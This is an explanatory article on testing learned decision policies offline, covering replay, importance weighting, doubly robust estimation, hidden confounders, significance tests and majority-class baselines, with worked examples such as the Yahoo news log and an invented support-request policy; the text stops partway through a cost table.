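# Comparing learned decision policies on recorded and simulated data: repeated runs, significance tests and trivial baselines

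## What does it mean to test a decision policy on recorded data?

A decision policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A streaming service uses one to fill the top slot of a listener's home page, and a self-driving car uses one to steer. Reading a machine-learned policy rarely shows whether it is good, so developers have to test it. The most direct way is to let the policy act on real people and measure the results. That costs money and can hurt someone, so developers often begin with recorded data. They give the policy past situations and score its choices.

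Recorded data shows only the results of the choices the old system made. Suppose the old system showed a listener a podcast, and the new policy would have picked a playlist. The record shows whether the listener played the podcast, but not what would have happened with the playlist.

### The vocabulary

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the streaming home page to set out the standard terms. The context, $x$, is what the policy can see when it chooses, here the user and circumstances such as the time of day. The action, $a$, is the item it recommends. The reward, $R$, is a number that scores what followed: 1 if the user streams the item, 0 if not. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each context, written $\pi(a \mid x)$, and a policy with no randomness in it puts probability 1 on a single action. The policy's value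 is the average reward it would earn over the contexts that arrive:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R], \quad \text{with } a \text{ drawn from } \pi(a \mid x)$$

The goal of offline testing is to estimate this number, or some stand-in for it, without deploying $\pi$. The data come from a log of past contexts, the actions taken and what followed. The logging policy is whoever or whatever chose those actions, such as last year's recommender, the doctors on a ward or a random-number generator.

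A policy under test may be fixed, or it may keep learning during the test. The textbook *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2026) traces fixed rules to batch learning, which analyses training data once and then "ships the result of the analysis into the world". Online learning repeatedly collects data, analyses it and acts on it, so the rule used for the hundredth user already reflects data from the first ninety-nine.

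A fixed policy's expected total reward over $T$ cases drawn from the same source is $T$ times its expected reward on one case, so the tester can score the records one at a time, in any order. Each choice a learning algorithm makes depends on all the feedback before it, so the test has to rebuild that history as it goes. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, prove that their offline estimate is accurate for a fixed policy once the log is long enough. They also show that, for learning algorithms in general, more data does not guarantee a more accurate estimate.

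Chance also affects the test itself. A run is one complete execution of training, evaluation or both, under one set of random draws, and the seed is the number that fixes those draws. With a different seed, the program may split the data differently or start training from another point, and the score will change. The number of runs a comparison needs depends partly on what the tester wants to know. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that, for robots, repeated trials show how much a trained policy's performance varies, while repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the results of training vary.

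### Why supervised learning is easier to test

Testing a decision policy on recorded data is harder than testing an image classifier. In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a known label, the test set contains the correct label for every example, and that label does not depend on the model's output. If a classifier outputs "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the correct label is still "cat". Researchers can therefore use one labelled set to score any number of models, including models built after the set was labelled.

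A log of decisions usually records the reward only for the action that the logging policy took. If a new policy would choose a different action, the log doesn't show what reward that action would have earned. Li, Chu and colleagues call evaluation in this setting "frustratingly difficult" compared with evaluation in supervised learning. The degree of difficulty depends on what the test data contain.

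### Three kinds of test data

Complete-outcome data show what every available action would have led to. One example comes from language-model routing, where the policy, called a router, reads a question and picks which of several language models should answer it. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 11,480 prompts to each of 20 small models and graded all 229,600 answers. A tester can then score any router over those models by looking up the grades of the answers from the models it picks. The same grades can be used to calculate a ceiling, the score of an imaginary router that picks a correct model whenever one exists. *LLMRouterBench* reports results for each dataset averaged over five runs with different seeds.

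Coverage like this takes a lot of computing time and money. The 20 small models took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, and a second pool of 13 flagship models cost $2,771.84 in fees. The data are also complete only for the actions on the list. RouterBench, a 2024 dataset that *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) reuses, holds the responses of 11 models to each of 36,497 queries. The 11 include the first Claude and Llama 2, but nobody can use the dataset to score a router that sends queries to models released since. Such data are rare outside the laboratory, though Seldin gives one everyday example, an investor who sees the next day's price of every stock, including the ones she did not buy.

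Running systems mostly produce partial-outcome data, which show only the result of the chosen action. In the Yahoo front page system that Li, Chu and colleagues studied, the log recorded some information about the user on each visit, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. It did not show how that user would have responded to the other articles in the pool. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not observe the outcome of the others. Testers can still score a new policy from such a log by keeping only the records where it makes the same choice as the logging policy, or by giving some records more weight than others, provided the logging policy varied its choices enough.

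A simulator is a program that takes the policy's action and computes what happens next. It returns an outcome for any action, including those missing from a log, but that outcome may be wrong. Li, Chu and colleagues argue that a good simulator is hard to build and that its errors affect the policy's score, so for a news page in 2010 they preferred the incomplete log. Robotics researchers tend to prefer simulation because a simulated robot resets instantly and breaks nothing. But Gao and colleagues note that the results depend on assumptions about how things look, move and touch, which may fail for difficult objects such as wet or transparent ones.

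### An invented example: 1,000 support requests

A small example makes the scores easier to compare. It is invented, and its numbers are round enough to check by hand.

A company has 1,000 recorded support requests. For each one, a policy must either answer the customer itself or pass the request to a human. Reviewers have determined that answering was right for 800 requests and passing was right for 200. Because their verdicts establish whether either action would be right for each request, these are complete-outcome data. Two learned policies, A and B, each choose an action for all 1,000 requests.

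| | Right where answering was right (800) | Right where passing was right (200) | Right in all (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 780 | 60 | 840 |
| Policy B | 740 | 80 | 820 |

The totals hide how far the two policies succeed and fail on the same requests, so a second count is useful:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 790 | 50 | 840 |
| A wrong | 30 | 130 | 160 |
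| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

A and B are both right or both wrong on 920 of the requests. The difference in their scores comes entirely from the other 80, where only A is right on 50 and only B is right on 30.

### Accuracy, agreement with the log and total reward

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a known correct action. Policy A has an accuracy of 84% and policy B one of 82%. (A policy that answered everything without reading it would get 80%, which takes some of the shine off both.)

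Agreement with the log is the share of decisions that match the recorded action, whether or not that action was right. Suppose the company's old system answered all 1,000 requests. Policy A answers 920 of them, including the 140 it should have passed on, so it agrees with the log 92% of the time. Policy B answers 860 and agrees 86% of the time. The policy that answers everything agrees 100% of the time but is the least accurate of the three. Agreement is a fair stand-in for accuracy if the people or systems behind the log chose well, but otherwise a policy scores higher for copying their mistakes.

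Testing on recorded data can also mark down a good decision because it differs from the recorded one. Driving researchers often score a planner, the part of the system that decides where the car goes, by how far its path lies from the recorded path. There is often more than one good way through a junction, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such scores often penalise valid alternatives.

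Total reward adds up what the decisions were worth, so it can count a serious mistake more heavily than a minor one. Suppose the company loses 1 unit of staff time when a policy hands over a request needlessly, and 5 units when it answers a customer who needed a human. Policy A makes 20 needless handovers and 140 wrong answers, for a loss of 720. Policy B makes 60 needless handovers and 120 wrong answers, for a loss of 660. B is less accurate but has the higher total reward, and this holds whenever a wrong answer loses more than twice as much as a needless handover. More data on accuracy would not reveal this, so someone has to decide how much each kind of mistake counts.

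### Open-loop, closed-loop and live tests

Each request so far has been unaffected by earlier decisions, but many decisions change the situation in which later ones are made. Seldin illustrates the difference with medical treatment. Treating one patient does not change the next patient's condition, but each treatment of the same patient changes the condition that the next treatment must address.

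An open-loop evaluation scores each decision on recorded situations that the policy's own actions do not change. If a driving policy steers left where the recorded car went straight, the next video frame still comes from the car that went straight. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions determine the situations it meets next, so the test requires a simulator or the real world. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, could run its closed-loop test only in the driving simulator CARLA, because its real-world sequences are recorded sensor data and cannot react to a planner's actions. It tested the same two planners both ways, but only the closed-loop test could measure how far each one got along the route, since the recording fixes the progress in open-loop replay.

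A test described as "closed-loop" may still replay part of a recording, so the term alone does not specify which parts of the world respond to the policy. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the simulator redraws the scene as the tested car moves, so the car's steering affects what it sees next. The other road users, however, follow their recorded paths, so a driver who would have braked for the car on a real road will not brake for it in the simulation.

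A live test runs the policy on real users, patients, roads or machines and measures the results. Websites do this with what Li, Chu and colleagues call a bucket test, in which the new algorithm serves a fraction of the traffic. They describe it as the ideal way to evaluate, but say that the engineering is expensive, a bad policy annoys real visitors, and online results vary so much over time that the comparison is hard to repeat. The obstacles are larger for cars. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, notes that most academic groups have trouble getting the vehicles, safety drivers and permits. Existing road tests are hard to compare because they use different vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures. Researchers therefore rely heavily on offline tests to decide which policies to test live.

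### Four statistical terms

Policy A beat policy B by two percentage points on one set of 1,000 requests. The gap would be somewhat different on another 1,000 requests from the same company, and four terms describe how much we can rely on the observed gap.

The standard error measures how far a score typically is from the value it would have over an unlimited number of similar cases. For a success rate $\hat{S}$ over $n$ independent cases, Gao and colleagues give it as $\sqrt{\hat{S}(1-\hat{S})/n}$. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for Policy A's 84% and about 11 percentage points for a robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials.

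A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For policy A it runs from roughly 81.7% to 86.3%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not, and that it assumes the statistical model is correct.

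A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a particular hypothesis, and every other assumption in the calculation, were true. The hypothesis is usually that there is no real difference. A result is conventionally called "statistically significant" when its p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two policies are equally good, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that they are. Overlapping confidence intervals also do not establish that a difference is due to chance. Policy B's interval runs from about 79.6% to 84.4% and overlaps A's, but Greenland and colleagues give a worked case in which two intervals overlap and a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*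 (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings of such results widespread in every group.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for 80% power at the 0.05 cut-off. By the same calculation, telling 84% from 82% takes about 5,500 requests per policy, far more than the company's 1,000. This calculation assumes the two policies faced separate sets of requests, but they faced the same ones.

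## How can a log score an action that was not taken?

Replay means feeding recorded situations to a new policy and scoring its choices against the record. When the record includes the outcome of every possible action, as it does for the support requests, replay is exact, and the only uncertainty left is whether the test cases resemble future ones.

### Replaying what the policy cannot influence

Some logs can be replayed exactly even though they don't record what each possible action would have led to. This requires that the policy not affect the recorded quantity and that the tester can calculate everything else. Stock control comes close to meeting these conditions, because the number of customers who want milk on Tuesday hardly depends on how much the shop ordered last week. A tester can therefore run a different ordering rule on the recorded demand and calculate what the shop would have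 sold, stored and run short of each day. If ten customers wanted a carton and the new rule would have put 12 on the shelf, the shop would have sold ten and paid to store two. With seven on the shelf, it would have sold seven and lost three sales.

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay to screen ordering rules that a language model writes as short programs. The real supermarket records used in its test show sales, which can be lower than demand. If a shop runs out of milk at noon, it records nothing for the customer who comes for milk at three, so the old ordering rule has affected the data after all. For days with signs of a stockout, Huang and colleagues treated sales as a lower limit on demand and estimated the rest with a statistical model, so the accuracy of the replay on those days depends on that model.

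Even a perfect replay covers only past demand, so Huang and colleagues add a margin, $\xi$, for the largest gap they expect between a rule's savings in replay and its savings after deployment. The system certifies a new rule as safe only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its savings over a reference rule is at least $\xi$. The true value of $\xi$ depends on future demand, so they estimate it from past shifts in demand. In the supermarket test, the system chose rules using 365 days of demand and was tested on the next 30 days. It beat the best of five classical rules in 20 of 30 product histories, and cut costs by an average of 9.2% in those 20.

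### Keeping only the records that match

A news page has no equivalent of recorded demand, because a visitor's response depends on the article displayed. For the Yahoo front page, Li and colleagues score a new policy by keeping only the visits where it agrees with the log:

1. Take the next logged visit and show the policy the context, but not the displayed article or the click.
2. Let the policy pick an article, using the context and the visits kept so far.
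3. If it picks the displayed article, count the click or non-click and add the visit to the policy's history, so that a learning policy can learn from it.
4. If it picks anything else, discard the visit and leave the policy exactly as it was.
5. After $T$ kept visits, divide the clicks by $T$.

Replay can give a badly wrong estimate if the logging policy chose articles to suit the visitor. Suppose half of a site's visitors are sports fans, who click on a sports story 10% of the time, while everyone else clicks on it 2% of the time. A policy that shows the sports story to everybody would get a 6% click rate. But suppose the logging policy showed the story to 90% of fans and 10% of other people. Out of 1,000 visitors, the matching records come from 450 fans and 50 others, who produce about 46 clicks. Replay gives a click rate of 9.2%, about one and a half times the true rate, because the matching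 visitors are mostly fans.

Uniformly random logging removes the problem. If each of $K$ articles has a $1/K$ chance of appearing on every visit, the policy's pick matches the log with probability $1/K$, whoever the visitor is and whether or not they would click. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits. This holds for the first kept visit, for the second given the first, and so on, so the whole sequence of kept visits has the same probability as it would if the policy were running live. The argument therefore applies to learning algorithms as well as fixed policies.

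This method keeps, on average, only one in $K$ logged visits, so $T$ usable visits need about $KT$ logged ones. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number needed is no more than $2K(T + \ln(1/\delta))$. With 20 articles, 100,000 usable visits take about two million logged ones.

A real log has a fixed length $L$, which leaves roughly $L/K$ usable visits. For a fixed policy with true click rate $g$, Li and colleagues prove that the replay estimate $\hat{g}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

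$$|\hat{g} - g| = O\left(\sqrt{\frac{K g}{L}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

The $O$ hides a constant, so the formula can't give an interval for a particular log, but it does show how the error scales. Making the log four times as long halves the error, and doubling the number of articles raises it by about 40%. The ordinary standard error scales the same way, because a small click rate $g$ measured on $L/K$ visits has a standard error of about $\sqrt{g/(L/K)}$.

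No such bound holds for learning algorithms in general. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, where the first always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 0. The first context is a coin flip, and the algorithm takes the first action forever if it is heads and the second forever if it is tails. The expected reward is 0.5 per step, but every run averages exactly 1 or exactly 0, so the error is 0.5 however long the run is.

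A live run would also score 1 or 0, so replay isn't the cause here. A single run of a learner, however long, can depend heavily on early luck. Averaging over separate runs reduces this effect. In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues describe a simple version, in which the tester cuts the log into $m$ parts and replays the learner from scratch on each. The error of the average then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. They call this wasteful because each part gives the learner only a short history. Li and colleagues note that, for some well-behaved algorithms, theory bounds how far a single run can deviate.

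### The Yahoo test

Li and colleagues tried replay on a slice of Yahoo's traffic in which the system chose articles at random. The data contained about 40 million events from the first ten days of November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment.

To see how much scores vary between runs, they ran three learning algorithms 100 times each on another random log, which covered more than four million visits in a single day. Each run used a random half of the visits. The first algorithm, ε-greedy, showed a random article 40% of the time and otherwise the one with the best click rate so far. UCB favours articles that are popular or have rarely been tried, and LinUCB does the same but takes the visitor's characteristics into account. Yahoo kept its true click rates secret, so the scores are multiples of an undisclosed constant.

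| Algorithm | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1.266 | 0.031 | 1.167 | 1.308 |
| UCB | 1.328 | 0.019 | 1.281 | 1.366 |
| LinUCB | 1.387 | 0.016 | 1.349 | 1.427 |

The standard deviations are between 1% and 2.5% of the means, so Li and colleagues conclude that one run on a large log is already quite reliable. That seems fair for gaps this big, though UCB's best run beat LinUCB's worst. All 100 runs also used the same day's visits, so the table doesn't show how scores vary from day to day.

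In the first part of the comparison with live traffic, a separate group of visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Li and colleagues extracted that sequence of choices and replayed it, as a fixed policy, on the random log from the same ten days. Live visitors kept seeing the same winning article and may have tired of it, so the researchers counted consecutive views of one article by one visitor as a single view. With this correction, the replayed and live click rates were very close on every day, and the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, as the theory predicts.

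The second part tested policies that change as clicks come in. One showed everybody the most popular article, another showed each of 18 age and gender groups its own most popular article, and a third predicted clicks from individual characteristics. The live system had unrecorded business rules, such as forcing an article onto the page for a set period, which made live click rates differ from the replayed ones. Li and colleagues therefore divided each policy's replayed click rate by its live one for each day, and checked whether the ratios of different policies rose and fell together. A line fitted to the daily ratios of the first two policies over 16 days had a slope of 1.019. For the first and third policies, over 18 days a year later, the slope was 1.113.

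These results support using replay to rank policies more than they support relying on its absolute numbers. Even the ranking can be unreliable when policies are close. If the line with slope 1.113 runs close to the origin, replay overstated one policy's performance by about 11% relative to the other's, and an offline lead smaller than that would be weak evidence. The test conditions also favoured replay, since the random log and the live traffic came from the same days and the same pool of articles.

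### Replay speeds up time for a learner

Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, object that discarding most of the log not only adds noise but also leaves the learner with less data to learn from. A learner replayed on $T$ visits learns from only about $T/K$ of them. Replay therefore estimates its performance after $T/K$ steps, while the tester usually wants to know its performance after $T$.

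A longer log would solve this if nothing changed, but a news article stays up for only a few hours to two days, so more data just brings in different articles. Suppose there are 20 articles and 100,000 people visit while they are available. A live learner can use all 100,000 visits to find out who likes what, while a replayed learner gets only about 5,000. With $K$ articles, the replayed learner in effect goes through time $K$ times too fast.

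This favours simple policies that learn quickly over better ones that learn slowly. Nicol and colleagues show this with simulated data on which LinUCB has the right model but takes a while to fit it, while UCB learns fast but ignores visitor characteristics. They want to know how the policies perform over 20,000 steps, but with ten articles replay stops after about 2,000. They also think the effect explains the result of a public contest on Yahoo data, scored by replay, in which the winner ignored visitor characteristics and closely resembled UCB. The live comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't answer the objection, because the live policies learned from the same random traffic that supplied the replay log rather than from their own visitors.

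Nicol and colleagues propose a remedy based on the bootstrap, a standard method that treats a dataset as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. From a log of $T$ visits, they draw $KT$ visits with replacement and replay the learner on this longer log, which gives it about $T$ usable visits. They repeat this many times, average the scores, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty.

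Each original visit now appears about $K$ times, so the learner could memorise it. To prevent this, Nicol and colleagues add a little random noise to the visitor characteristics each time, with less noise for larger logs. In simulations, the bootstrap estimate's error fell much faster than plain replay's. They got a similar result for UCB on Yahoo data, where plain replay tended to underestimate click rates on small batches. However, the "true" click rate in that test was an average over 100 replays of a larger sample, not a live measurement.

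The method has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. It assumes that nothing changes within the stretch of log being resampled, so they cut the Yahoo data into about 630 pieces, each with a fixed set of articles. Longer pieces combine data from before and after real changes, while shorter ones give noisier estimates. Their proof also covers only policies that have stopped learning, although the method was designed for policies that are still learning. The evidence that it works for those comes from experiments.

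### Weighting the records

Few companies will show random articles to everyone, and no hospital will assign treatments at random just to produce a good log. When some actions were more likely than others, a tester can correct for this by weighting the records differently, provided the log includes the probability of each action taken.

Write $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for the new one. The importance weight of a record is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it:

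$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

If the logging policy took an action half as often as the new policy would, each record of it counts double. To see why this works, fix a context $x$ and let $\bar{r}(x,a)$ be the average reward for action $a$ in it. The logging policy takes each action with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the average weighted reward is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\bar{r}(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\bar{r}(x,a)$$

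The logging probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn in that context. Averaging over all $n$ records gives the importance-weighted estimate:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

On the sports page, each click from a fan counts as $1/0.9$ clicks and each click from anyone else counts as $1/0.1$. The 45 clicks from fans become 50 and the one click from the others becomes 10, for a total of 60 clicks per 1,000 visitors, which is the correct rate of 6%.

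For example, a log might contain 1,000 events with two possible actions, where the logging policy picked action 2 with probability 0.1 regardless of context. A new policy that always picks action 2 matches the log on 100 events, 30 of them successes. Each matching event has a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and the others have a weight of 0, so the estimated success rate is $30 \times 10 / 1{,}000 = 0.30$.

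The 1,000 in the denominator makes this look better supported than it is. Everything known about action 2 comes from 100 records, and 30 successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39. Effective sample size puts a number on this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, it is $1{,}000^2 / (100 \times 10^2) = 100$. Here anybody could have counted the matches, but the formula is more useful when the weights are uneven. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and a single record has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what happened to one person. (Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply, which makes matters worse.)

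Plain importance weighting has an awkward feature. Suppose that, by luck, the logging policy had picked action 2 on 110 events instead of 100, with 33 successes. The success rate is still 30%, but the estimate rises to $33 \times 10 / 1{,}000 = 0.33$. The self-normalised estimate avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

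With 110 matches, it gives $330 / 1{,}100 = 0.30$. It has a small bias in finite samples but usually varies less than the plain estimate. It also stays within the range of the observed rewards, whereas the plain estimate of a success rate can exceed 1.

How well these methods work depends largely on the logging policy. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that picks among the ten best, which uniform logging almost never shows. In the simulation, 1,000 records from a logging policy that concentrated on promising items were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform logging. They also show that the best log for testing a policy needn't come from running that policy. When the rewards are known, the best logging policy takes each action in proportion to the new policy's probability of taking it times the square root of its success rate. Successes add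 more to the variance of the estimate than failures do, so collecting more records where successes are common makes the estimate more precise.

### Adding a prediction of the reward

Another approach is to train a model on the log to predict the reward $\hat{r}(x,a)$ of any action in any context, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would pick. This uses every record and gives steady estimates. But the model's errors affect the score directly, and they tend to be largest for the rarest actions in the log. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* describes a log with a million records of one action and a hundred of another. A model that has to trade off accuracy between the two will fit the first well and the second badly, even though the new policy may well choose the second.

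Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine prediction with weighting. For a new policy that picks a single action $\pi(x)$ in each context, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat{r}(x_i, \pi(x_i)) + w_i\big(R_i - \hat{r}(x_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the action the new policy would take. The second is the model's error on the logged action, weighted to estimate the model's error on the new policy's choices.

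Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.25 for action 2. On the 100 matching events the true rate was 0.30, so the average error is 0.05, and adding it to the prediction gives an estimate of 0.30. If there are 110 matches by chance, with 33 successes, the estimate is 0.305, much closer to 0.30 than the 0.33 from plain weighting. The extra matches now inflate only the correction, which is small if the model is accurate.

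A "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the logging probabilities or the model is correct. If the logging probabilities are correct, the second term cancels the model's error on average, however bad the model is. If the model is correct, its errors average to zero, whatever the weights are. The estimate can still be badly off when both are wrong.

These formulas score fixed policies. To test a learner on a non-uniform log, the tester still has to build up a history, and can do so by keeping each matching record with a probability that offsets the logging policy's uneven choice of actions. This throws away even more data than replay on a uniform log. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues recover some of that data by using the discarded records in the doubly robust estimate, though not in the learner's history. They also let the tester keep more records, which adds some bias. The bias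 can build up over a long history because each wrongly kept record influences later choices. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses doubly robust estimation for the value of a fixed policy and replay for how fast a policy learns.

### Missing actions, guessed probabilities and hidden reasons

All of these corrections require the logging policy to have tried the actions that the new policy would take. If an action never appears in the log, it has no records to weight, so plain importance weighting counts it as earning nothing. If the new policy picks such an action half the time, and the action would succeed 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.15 too low, and a longer log won't change that. A reward model can predict a reward for the missing action, but the doubly robust correction can't fix errors in that prediction without records of the action. The problem is common because many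 systems always pick the option they rate highest and companies keep adding new products. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate new actions, or untried actions in a log with no randomness.

Strehl and colleagues partly solved this problem for systems that change over time. If a website showed only advertisement A on Monday and only B on Tuesday, and the two days brought similar visitors, the log is as good as one in which a coin flip chose between A and B. Strehl and colleagues estimate from the log how often each action appeared for each kind of visitor, and use the estimates in place of the unknown probabilities.

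Small errors in these estimates can greatly change a record's weight. If the true probability is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the record counts twice as much as it should. Strehl and colleagues therefore raise any estimate below a set floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.05, a record with an estimated probability of 0.01 has a weight of 20 instead of 100. This makes rarely shown actions look worse than they are, which Strehl and colleagues consider the safer mistake because a policy built on such actions won't get an inflated score.

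They checked the method on 64.7 million random Yahoo events, which gave them a reliable value for a test policy. They then built a non-random log from these events and tried to recover that value from it. The estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of floors, but extremely low floors made them too high. Treating the log as uniformly random gave an estimated click rate 2.4 times that of random choice, which was far too high.

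Unrecorded reasons for the logged choices are a more serious problem, because they can't be detected from the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments based partly on the chart and partly on unrecorded intuition. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but the doctor can see that half are robust and half are frail. Robust patients recover 80% of the time and frail ones 40%, and the drug has no effect. The doctor gives it to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones.

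Of the 500 treated patients, 380 (76%) recover, compared with 220 (44%) of the 500 untreated ones. According to the charts, every patient had a 50% chance of treatment, so importance weighting gives a recovery rate of 76% for a policy that treats everyone. The true rate is 60%, the same as for treating no one. The sports page example had the same problem, but here the log doesn't record which patients were likelier to recover anyway, as it recorded which readers were fans. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, and a reward model fitted to the same charts would make the same mistake.

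Hidden reasons for the actions aren't a problem if a computer chose them at random with known probabilities. Otherwise, the survey recommends sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the choices and outcomes, then calculates the range of policy values consistent with that limit. If a new treatment policy beats the old one across the whole range, the conclusion holds for hidden factors within the limit. If the range is wide, the survey advises against trusting the evaluation without further data. The analyst has to set the limit by judging how the doctors made their choices, because it can't be determined from the charts.

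### Two recent applications

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) faced most of these problems in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, which examined whether tutoring software could choose exercises of a better difficulty. The largest of their four logs came from Pix, a platform that teaches digital skills, and covered 100,000 students and almost three million answers. The reward for a correct answer increased with the exercise's difficulty, and wrong answers earned none.

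The logs didn't contain the probability of each choice, so Girard and colleagues estimated how the difficulty of the exercises varied with student ability at each step. They had to leave out the first step on Pix because every student got the same exercise there, so the log had no data on alternatives. They then scored each policy with several estimators and treated agreement between the estimators as a sign of reliability.

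On Pix, the best new policy scored higher than the existing one under every estimator, but the estimated gain ranged from 25% with the reward model alone to 39% with self-normalised weights and 53% with plain importance weighting. Estimates for the existing system's behaviour at the last step also varied, from 1.78 with plain weighting to 2.17 with self-normalised weighting, against a reference value of 1.98. Girard and colleagues attribute this to the easy exercises the system set early on, which provide little information about the harder ones it set later.

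On an older log from another platform, ASSISTments, the estimators gave opposite results on whether a new policy would beat the existing system. The reward model estimated 0.787 for its best policy, against 0.651 for the existing system, but self-normalised weighting gave the same policy 0.537, against 0.641. The model predicted gains from harder exercises that the students' answers did not support. Anyone relying on the model alone would have picked a policy that was probably worse than the existing one.

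The Pix gain is promising, but it is in solving hard exercises, which isn't the same as learning. It also depends on ability estimates that use each student's complete record, including answers given after the decision being scored, which a live tutor wouldn't have. Students may also have chosen some exercises themselves, knowing things about their own ability that the log doesn't contain, like the doctor with an unrecorded intuition.

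With a small log, the same formulas can give unreliable estimates. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated a health coach built on a language model, using 280 rated replies from seven students. They compared always using a tool, such as web search or a program that analyses the user's data, with never using one. They estimated the logging probabilities and capped the weights at 50. On their combined score, always using a tool got 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and never using one got 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). On a simpler score that left out user satisfaction, never using a tool scored higher, with 0.328 against 0.229.

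Ozolcer and Bae also split the seven students into four groups by health literacy and self-confidence, so at least one group had only one person. They found that constant tool use seemed to harm confident students with low health literacy, but they present the findings as early.

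## Which trivial policies must a learned policy beat?

The most basic policy that a learned policy must beat is the majority-class baseline, which always takes the action that was most often right in the training data. Its accuracy is the share of test cases where that action is right. If answering was the most common correct action in the company's training data, as it is among the 1,000 test requests, the baseline answers every request and scores 80%.

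A perfect policy would beat the baseline by 20 points and policy A, at 84%, beats it by four, so A covers a fifth of the distance. B, at 82%, covers a tenth. If each action had been right half the time, 84% would have covered about two-thirds of the distance. (Whether a four-point lead could be luck is a question for a significance test.)

The tester has to identify the majority action on the training data. Identifying it on the test data would give the baseline information that no policy has when deployed, and the resulting advantage is larger when there are few test cases. If two actions are equally likely to be right, the one that is right more often in a set of 20 test cases will be right in about 59% of them on average, though nobody could have predicted which one it would be. With 1,000 cases, the advantage over 50% falls to about one percentage point.

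### Balanced accuracy

A policy can reach high accuracy while getting most of the rarer cases wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of the policy's accuracy on each kind of case, makes this easier to see. Policy A is right on 97.5% of the requests that needed an answer and 30% of those that needed a human, so its balanced accuracy is 63.75%. Policy B is right on 92.5% and 40%, which gives 66.25%.

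When accuracy is computed separately on the two kinds of request and then averaged, any policy that ignores the request scores 50%, whatever the mix of requests. If it answers with probability $p$, it is right on a share $p$ of the requests it should answer and $1-p$ of those it should pass on, which average to 50%. This covers always answering, always passing and tossing a coin, however biased.

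B now leads because balanced accuracy weights each of the 200 requests that needed a human four times as heavily as each of the other 800. A missed handover therefore lowers the score four times as much as a needless one. This ratio depends only on how common the two kinds of request are. If only 50 of the 1,000 requests had needed a human, a missed handover would have lowered the score 19 times as much, even if the harm to each customer were the same.

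### Setting the costs directly

The company can choose the ratio itself. Suppose a needless handover always costs 1 unit, and vary the cost of a missed one:

| Cost of a missed handover | Policy A | Policy B | Always answer | Always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 800 |
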